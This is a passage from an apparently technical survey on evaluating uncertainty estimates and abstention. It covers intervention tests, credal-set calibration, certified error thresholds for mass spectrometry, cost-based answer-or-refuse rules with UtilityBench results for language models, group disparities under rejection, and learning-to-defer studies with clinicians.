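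*Can we trust our models?* (2026) accepts the central point of the bias argument but disputes how much follows from it. The paper proves that a second-order model with calibrated epistemic uncertainty cannot include bias in its spread. It also argues that such a model can still be trusted locally, so leaving out bias does not make an estimate worthless everywhere. The disagreement is partly about what "epistemic" means. An estimate that leaves out bias is incomplete if the word covers every reducible error, but not if it covers only the spread of the model's own beliefs.

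A method can also do well on an ordering test but fail in a simulation. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) used simulated data to compare evidential models with a reference distribution. According to Jiménez and colleagues, that work and related analyses found that a regularisation setting largely controls the size of evidential estimates, so the estimates are meaningful only relative to one another. The regret–coverage curve uses only relative values, so the evidential network's first place on CIFAR-10H does not contradict this criticism.

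### Changing the data on purpose

Researchers can also test a method on real data by making a change whose effect on uncertainty they know. Removing training examples doesn't change the true aleatoric uncertainty, so a sound aleatoric estimate should stay nearly the same, while the epistemic estimate should usually rise.

Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble on all the taxi records and took its noise variance, 0.1218, as their best estimate of the true value. They then trained each method on 1% of the records. The average noise estimate was 0.1222 for the deep ensemble, 0.1284 for MC-dropout, 0.1754 for the Laplace approximation and 1.8859 for a variational Bayesian network.

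Most of the variational network's estimate must therefore be something other than noise. The deep ensemble's near-perfect result may overstate its accuracy, because another ensemble supplied the reference and could share its errors. The average also hides that the noise estimates were further from the reference on inputs where the networks were more biased.

Mucsányi and colleagues made a similar change when they artificially added epistemic uncertainty to a data set. If the entropy decomposition worked, the two estimates should have become less correlated. Their correlation did not fall considerably, which is better evidence of a failure than the high correlation on the unchanged data.

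Adding label noise is a less clean intervention. If every label in a two-class problem is certain and someone flips 20% of them at random, the true aleatoric uncertainty under Brier loss rises from 0 to 0.32, and an aleatoric estimate should rise by the same amount. But a model also learns less from each noisy example, so its true epistemic uncertainty may grow too. A correct epistemic estimate may therefore rise after the flips instead of staying constant.

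### A calibration test for credal sets

These checks need simulated data, repeated labels or a very large data set, but one check for credal sets works with a single label per input. A credal set is valid if it contains the true label distribution. *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) tests a consequence of validity.

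The credal set contains every mixture of an ensemble's outputs. It is valid if it contains the true distribution at every input. In that case, some choice of mixture gives the true distribution everywhere, and that choice is calibrated because the true distribution is. So if no mixture is calibrated, the set is not valid.

The mixture has to be free to vary between inputs, as a small example shows. Two networks estimate the probability of pneumonia for two kinds of X-ray:

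| | Ordinary X-rays | Portable X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Network 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Network 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The credal set contains the truth for both kinds of X-ray. But an earlier test by Mortier and colleagues would wrongly count against the set, because it allowed only one mixture for all inputs. Ordinary X-rays need all the weight on network 1 and portable ones need it all on network 2, so no single mixture is right for both. The new test trains another network to choose the weights for each input, using a loss that rewards calibrated probabilities, such as the Brier loss.

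Even a perfectly calibrated mixture has some measured calibration error on a finite test set. To estimate how large an error chance alone would produce, methods of this kind repeatedly draw artificial labels from the mixture's predictions, which makes the mixture calibrated by construction, and measure the error each time. If the error on the real labels is larger than nearly all of these errors, the test rejects the credal set.

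Passing is much weaker evidence. Suppose half of the X-rays have a true probability of 0.9 and half have 0.5, and the credal set is the interval from 0.65 to 0.75 for all of them. The interval never contains the true probability. The set still passes because it contains a mixture that always predicts 0.7, which is calibrated since 70% of all the patients have pneumonia. A set that contains every possible distribution also passes, although it gives the user no information. A bad credal set may also pass if the test set is too small to distinguish its calibration error from chance.

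The test can also reject a valid credal set, because it examines only the mixture that the additional network finds, and that network can give the mixture poor weights. Jürgens and colleagues report that the test makes fewer false rejections than the earlier one and is better at detecting invalid sets.

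## From a ranking to a decision to abstain or defer

An uncertainty score ranks a hospital's X-rays, but the hospital still needs a cut-off to decide which ones its classifier may read alone. The best cut-off depends on how serious the different errors are and on who reads the X-rays that the classifier passes on.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Suppose the hospital will tolerate a 10% error rate among the classifier's accepted predictions. It could take labelled X-rays that the classifier did not train on and relax the threshold until 10% of the accepted predictions are wrong. The true error rate would then be about as likely to be above 10% as below it, because one sample gives only an estimate.

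Geifman and El-Yaniv's method for choosing a cut-off adds a safety margin. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, applied it to mass spectrometry, where a model tries to identify a molecule from the masses of its fragments. The model ranks up to 256 candidate molecules for each spectrum. The best model in the study put the right molecule first for only 17% of the test spectra and among the top 20 for 57%, so a chemist needs to know which answers to trust. The procedure has six steps:

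1. Split the 17,556 labelled test spectra into a calibration half and an evaluation half.
2. Choose a target error rate $r^*$ and an acceptable chance $\delta$ of missing it. Jürgens and colleagues set $\delta=0.001$.
3. Sort the calibration spectra by confidence and try a threshold in the middle.
4. Count the accepted spectra and the errors among them. From these two counts, compute an upper limit on the true error rate, using the binomial formula given earlier for small retained sets.
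5. If the limit is below $r^*$, relax the threshold. Otherwise tighten it. Repeat, halving the search range each time.
6. Keep the threshold that accepts the most spectra with a limit below $r^*$.

The binomial formula holds for one threshold chosen in advance, but repeatedly halving a list of 8,778 spectra can test up to 14 thresholds. The procedure therefore computes each limit with $\delta/14$ instead of $\delta$, so that the chances of failure add up to at most $\delta$.

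The table shows the results on the evaluation half. An answer counts as wrong in the first pair of columns if the right molecule is not ranked first, and in the second pair if the right molecule is not in the top 20.

| Target error rate | Accepted (first place) | Wrong | Accepted (top 20) | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | – | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| 15% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 32.7% | 12.8% |
| 20% | 5.1% | 13.1% | 42.5% | 17.4% |
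| 30% | 8.7% | 24.5% | 64.9% | 28.0% |
| 40% | 13.1% | 38.7% | 88.4% | 37.7% |

The error rate stayed below the target in every row. The margin is widest where the procedure accepts few spectra, because a small sample gives only a loose upper limit on the error rate. Even with no errors, the procedure needs at least 91 accepted calibration spectra to bring that limit below 10%.

The guarantee holds for any score, because a worse score gets a stricter threshold, which accepts fewer predictions. Jürgens and colleagues also tried scores based on the model's uncertainty about individual features of the molecule. These ranked the errors in one ensemble's top candidates hardly better than chance, with a normalised AURC of 0.92, compared with 0.35 for the entropy of the average distribution over candidate molecules. A hospital could certify a threshold on either kind of score, so a certified error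 rate is not evidence that the score measures uncertainty well.

### When the data change

The guarantee assumes that the calibration data and future inputs are exchangeable, as they are when all are drawn independently from the same source.

Suppose 90% of the X-rays that a classifier accepts are ordinary ones, with an error rate of 3%, and 10% come from a portable machine, with an error rate of 20%. The overall error rate is 4.7%, which meets a target of 5%. If the portable share of accepted X-rays rises to 40%, the overall error rate rises to 9.8%, even though the classifier, the threshold and the error rate on each kind of X-ray have not changed. A larger calibration set from before the change would only have given a more precise estimate of the original error rate.

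The check on the evaluation half could not reveal this kind of failure, because both halves came from the same benchmark. That benchmark differs from a laboratory in at least two ways: it limits candidate lists to 256 molecules, and the right molecule is always on the list. When Jürgens and colleagues removed the limit, about 59% of the lists had more than 256 candidates, and the share of spectra with the right molecule ranked first fell from 17.8% to 14.7%. The scores that had worked best still did, but a threshold calibrated on the short lists has no guarantee on the long ones. If the right molecule is missing from the database, every answer is wrong, regardless of confidence.

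The binomial formula also assumes that the spectra are independent, but the 17,556 spectra come from only 2,998 molecules. If the model tends to get all of a molecule's spectra right or all of them wrong, the calibration half contains less information than the formula assumes.

### The costs of errors and refusals

A limit on the error rate counts all errors alike. To take account of their consequences, let a correct answer be worth 1, let a wrong answer lose $L$, and let a refusal cost $C$. If the answer is right with probability $p$, answering is worth $p-(1-p)L$ on average, and refusing is worth $-C$. The system should answer when

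$$p-(1-p)L\;\ge\;-C,\qquad\text{which means}\qquad p\;\ge\;\frac{L-C}{1+L}.$$

With $C=1$, the system should answer only if its probability of being right is at least 0.6 when $L=4$, or at least 0.9 when $L=19$. If it is 80% likely to be right, answering is worth 0 on average when $L=4$, which is better than the $-1$ for refusing, but $-3$ when $L=19$, which is worse. If a wrong answer is penalized no more than a refusal, the system should always answer. Chow's rule is the special case in which $L$ is the same for every input.

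This rule needs the probability itself, which a rejection curve does not test. A model can rank its predictions well and still have inaccurate probabilities. In Albzour and Lam's experiment on cervical cells, the ensemble had a better AURC than the single network and made no errors on the most certain 72.8% of its predictions. But its probabilities differed from its accuracy by 3.4 percentage points on average, compared with 2.5 for the single network.

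The ensemble also missed more abnormal images (14 versus 10) but raised fewer false alarms (11 versus 21). Without deferral, the ensemble is the worse system if a missed abnormality is more than 2.5 times as harmful as a false alarm.

When $L$ varies between inputs, even a perfect ranking by probability of error can be the wrong one. Suppose one question has $p=0.9$ and $L=19$, and another has $p=0.7$ and $L=1$. Answering the first is worth $-1$ on average and answering the second is worth $0.4$, so the system should prefer to answer the second, although its answer is more likely to be wrong.

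### Equal AURC, unequal cost

*UtilityBench* turns this into a proof that the area under the risk–coverage curve can hide differences in cost. The proof compares AURC with the area under a utility curve. This curve starts with every question refused, adds the system's answers from the most confident to the least, and tracks the average value per question. With $n$ questions, the answer at rank $j$ has the weight

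$$w_j=\frac{n-j+\tfrac12}{n^2},$$

which falls in equal steps, as the weights in AUGRC do.

Take two systems that give the same answers and are both wrong on questions $a$ and $b$, where an error on $b$ costs more. The first system ranks $a$ at position $r$ and $b$ at a later position $s$, and the second swaps them. Both have errors at the same positions, so their accuracy and AURC are identical. But the first system's utility area is larger by

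$$\frac{(s-r)(L_b-L_a)}{n^2}.$$

In the example with ten predictions, two of the errors were at ranks 5 and 10. If one of these errors has a penalty of 1 and the other a penalty of 50, ranking the error with the larger penalty last instead of fifth raises the area by $5\times49/100=2.45$, which is more than the value of answering every question correctly.

The two areas can rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose one system is wrong only on $b$, at rank 10, and another is wrong only on $a$, at rank 5. The first has the better AURC because its error comes later. The utility weight at rank 5 is 11 times the weight at rank 10, so the second has the larger utility area whenever $1+L_b$ is more than 11 times $1+L_a$. With $L_a = 1$, this happens when $L_b$ exceeds 21.

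Weighting each error in AURC by its cost is not enough to fix this, because it leaves out the value of correct answers. If a correct answer is worth 1, an answer with $p=0.1$ and $L=0.1$ has an expected error cost of 0.09 and a net expected value of 0.01. An answer with $p=0.9$ and $L=1$ has an expected error cost of 0.10 and a net expected value of 0.80. Cost-weighted AURC would rank the first answer ahead of the second because its expected error cost is slightly lower.

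### Language models that answer too often

*UtilityBench* also tests language models on 15,000 questions. Half are answerable. The others lack necessary information or rest on false premises, and refusing to answer them earns the full value of 1. To estimate the penalty for a wrong answer, several language models compared questions in groups of four and picked the questions where an error would do the most and the least harm. A statistical model converted these choices into penalties between 0.07 and 105, with the median set to 2. The penalty for refusing an answerable question is also 2.

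The table shows four of the 20 models. UtilityAUC is the utility area, rescaled so that 0 is the worst possible result and 1 is the best. The shares of wrong and refused answers follow from the rates the paper reports.

| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75% | 22% | 3% | 62% | 0.730 |
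| Qwen3.5 Plus | 61% | 22% | 17% | 88% | 0.757 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61% | 13% | 27% | 90% | 0.820 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62% | 16% | 23% | 92% | 0.823 |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered the most questions correctly of all 20 models but came 14th on UtilityAUC because it rarely refused. Qwen3.5 Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash were right equally often, and Gemini did better mainly by refusing where Qwen gave wrong answers. However, these results depend on the benchmark's mix of questions. A user who rarely asks unanswerable questions would benefit less from frequent refusal.

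Extra reasoning before answering did not reliably help. With it, all four models tested answered more of the answerable questions correctly but refused fewer of the unanswerable ones. UtilityAUC rose from 0.699 to 0.732 for GPT-5.6 Luna at its highest reasoning setting, and fell from 0.748 to 0.691 for MiMo V2.5. Asking models to weigh the risk of each question also had mixed effects, and a simpler hint about refusing worked better for three of the four models.

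The main comparison used only each model's choice to answer or refuse, so it tested decisions more than uncertainty scores. On a sample of 3,000 questions, ordering the answers by the models' stated confidence raised UtilityAUC by 0.03 to 0.07. Stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the models' decisions did not reflect.

The costs are the weakest part of any such calculation. When 25 people made the same comparisons on 1,500 questions, their ranking of the costs correlated at 0.71 with the language models' ranking. The order of the 20 models was fairly stable for refusal costs between 0.5 and 4, but changed substantially at 16 and above.

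Some work only ranks the penalties for different outcomes. For checking scientific claims, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) assumes that endorsing an unsupported claim is worse than rejecting a supported one, and that abstaining has no penalty. This ranking is reasonable, but it cannot determine a threshold. If abstaining has no penalty and a correct answer earns no reward, a system can never do better than to abstain on everything. The paper therefore reports the error rate over a range of thresholds and leaves the choice to the user.

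### Groups that rejection leaves worse off

A guaranteed error rate is an average over all the cases the system accepts. Jones and colleagues warned in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) that rejection can lower the average error rate while widening the gaps in accuracy between groups. For example, a hypothetical classifier might assess 1,000 patients, 100 of whom belong to a minority that is rare in the training data, and reject its uncertain predictions.

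| Group | Patients | Accuracy before | Rejected | Wrong among the rejected | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 90% | 180 | 72 | 97.5% |
| Minority | 100 | 60% | 40 | 10 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 87% | 220 | 82 | 93.8% |

For the minority, the classifier is right on 75% of the predictions it rejects but only 50% of those it keeps, so rejection lowers the group's accuracy. This happens when a classifier is confidently wrong, for instance because it relies on a feature that is associated with the disease in most patients but not in this group. The bottom row alone makes rejection appear to work well.

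Jones and colleagues found that rejection can work well if the classifier is equally accurate on all groups before any rejection. According to the survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), they achieved this with group distributionally robust optimisation, a training method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss. It may therefore be better to improve the classifier before adjusting the uncertainty threshold.

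More recent work also examines who gets rejected. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that abstention can amplify existing disparities where uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that researchers typically check fairness only for coarse groups, which can hide problems in smaller ones. Its method abstains only when the data contain enough evidence to rule out both possible predictions, so a subgroup's small size is not enough to cause abstention.

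The burden of rejection is sometimes spread evenly across groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict how pupils will do on questions, with a threshold that rejected 20% of predictions. Rejection rates were between 19% and 22% for every gender category, but rose with age, from 15–18% in Years 5 to 8 to 22–29% in Years 9 to 11. The paper attributes this rise to harder cases rather than unfair treatment. Even equal rejection rates would not show that the remaining predictions are equally accurate for each group, and the example above shows that the harm can occur in those predictions.

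A hospital could set a separate threshold for each group, but it would need enough labelled cases from each. Certifying an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 accepted cases with no errors, even for a single threshold fixed in advance. The hospital may not have that many labelled cases of a rare disease.

The group at risk can also be a class of patients with the same diagnosis. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, graded photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Two of the four grades require treatment. They deferred 20% of the photographs and measured how many of the remaining patients who needed treatment the network had classed as safe. The network stayed the same, and only the deferral score changed:

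| Deferral score | Patients needing treatment classed as safe |
|---|---|
| One minus the largest probability | 44% |
| Entropy | 40% |
| Mutual information | 34% |
| Score for the critical grades | 30% |

One minus the largest probability is the right score for reducing the number of errors, but it was the worst of the ten scores in the study at detecting these particular errors. If most photographs show healthy eyes, a network can confidently call a diseased eye healthy, and that prediction will then have a low score and be kept.

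The new score looks at each critical grade $k$ separately. It divides the variance of that grade's probability over repeated runs of the network by twice its mean $\mu_k$:

$$C_k=\frac{\operatorname{Var}[p_k]}{2\mu_k}.$$

The deferral score is the larger of the two values. The sum of $C_k$ over all grades approximates mutual information. Dividing by the mean probability gives disagreement about a rare grade more weight. A variance of 0.0025 gives a score of about 0.021 if the mean is 0.06, but only 0.0025 if the mean is 0.5.

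This advantage did not hold for every network. With MC-dropout, the new score was only slightly better than mutual information over the whole range of coverages. A different score by Toure and Stephens, which rises when probability moves between safe and critical grades from run to run, was much better than both. Even in the best case in the table, the network classed as safe 30% of the retained patients who needed treatment. A hospital would have to improve the network before relying on any of these scores.

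### When the expert is worse than the model

Whoever receives the deferred cases can also make errors on them. Suppose a classifier defers 200 cases. It would have been right on 70% of them, but the expert who receives them is right on only 60%. The classifier would have made 60 errors and the expert makes 80, so deferral adds 20 errors.

A rejection curve would still show an improvement. If the classifier makes 40 errors on the other 800 cases, its accuracy rises from 90% on all cases to 95% on those it keeps. But the combined accuracy of the classifier and the expert falls to 88%.

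The decision should depend on the difference between the two. Let $T(x)$ be the classifier's expected loss on input $x$, let $h(x)$ be the expert's, and let $c$ be the price of the expert's time. The system should defer when

$$T(x)-h(x)>c.$$

Ordering cases by the classifier's uncertainty is best only if $T(x)-h(x)$ gives the same order, as it does when the expert is equally good at all of them. If the expert makes the best possible prediction on every case, this difference is the regret, as in the epistemic reject option. If the same cases are hard for the expert and the classifier, deferring the most uncertain ones may gain very little.

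Learning to defer is the branch of machine learning that takes the expert's abilities into account. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the framework in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag with proving in 2020 that training with certain losses leads to the best possible deferral policy. The training data must include both the expert's answers and the correct labels. One method trains a classifier and a second model that predicts the expert's errors, then defers according to the difference in confidence. Another trains the classifier and the deferral score jointly, with a loss that penalises mistakes by whichever makes the decision, the classifier or the expert.

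*L2D-Clinical* also notes that an earlier system, which sent 36% of its cases to radiologists, assumed that the human is always more reliable on deferred cases. The paper drops this assumption and learns when to pass a clinical text from one language model to another.

### People change when they receive deferred cases

These methods usually treat $h(x)$ as a fixed property of the expert. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) argues that people's performance falls as their workload grows, so the effect of deferring one case depends on how many the expert has already seen.

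The mix of deferred cases matters too. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where only 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. With about 10% of all X-rays deferred, the methods deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. This may be a sensible use of an expert's time, but it means collapsed lungs make up a much larger share of the cases the expert sees than of those in the clinic.

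They then asked 226 people to classify 150 pictures of galaxies that one of the methods had deferred. People who saw mostly one type of galaxy were less accurate on that type than people who saw a more balanced mix, whichever type it was. Research on visual search would predict the opposite, that people miss the rare type. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a balanced set and began to doubt their own judgement after a long run of identical answers. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, and radiologists who know how common each disease is may behave differently.

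Clinicians also made different errors when they knew that an AI system had abstained. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, based on the records of 45 real cases. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of the three. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, a random half of the clinicians saw all of the system's predictions. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to mislead them.

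On the conditions with misleading predictions, clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62% of the time, compared with 50% when they saw the predictions. Hiding the predictions recovered part of this loss, but clinicians who knew that the system had abstained were significantly more likely than clinicians working alone to leave patients who needed treatment untreated. This happened even though every clinician in this group had confirmed in advance that an abstention did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. The effect was strongest among those who had not used AI in their practice before.

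Jabbour and colleagues tested an almost ideal deferral rule. They used the true diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. A real uncertainty score would leave some wrong predictions visible, so its benefit would probably be smaller. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could also have affected the comparison with clinicians working alone.

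Most evaluations of deferral do not involve clinicians. Researchers collect people's and the model's answers separately, then calculate how accurate the two would be together. This assumes that people handle a deferred case as they would if no AI were present. The rise in untreated patients is evidence against that assumption, and undertreatment may be the more harmful error in this condition. A hospital that wants to estimate $h(x)$ therefore has to measure how its clinicians perform on cases they know the system has deferred.
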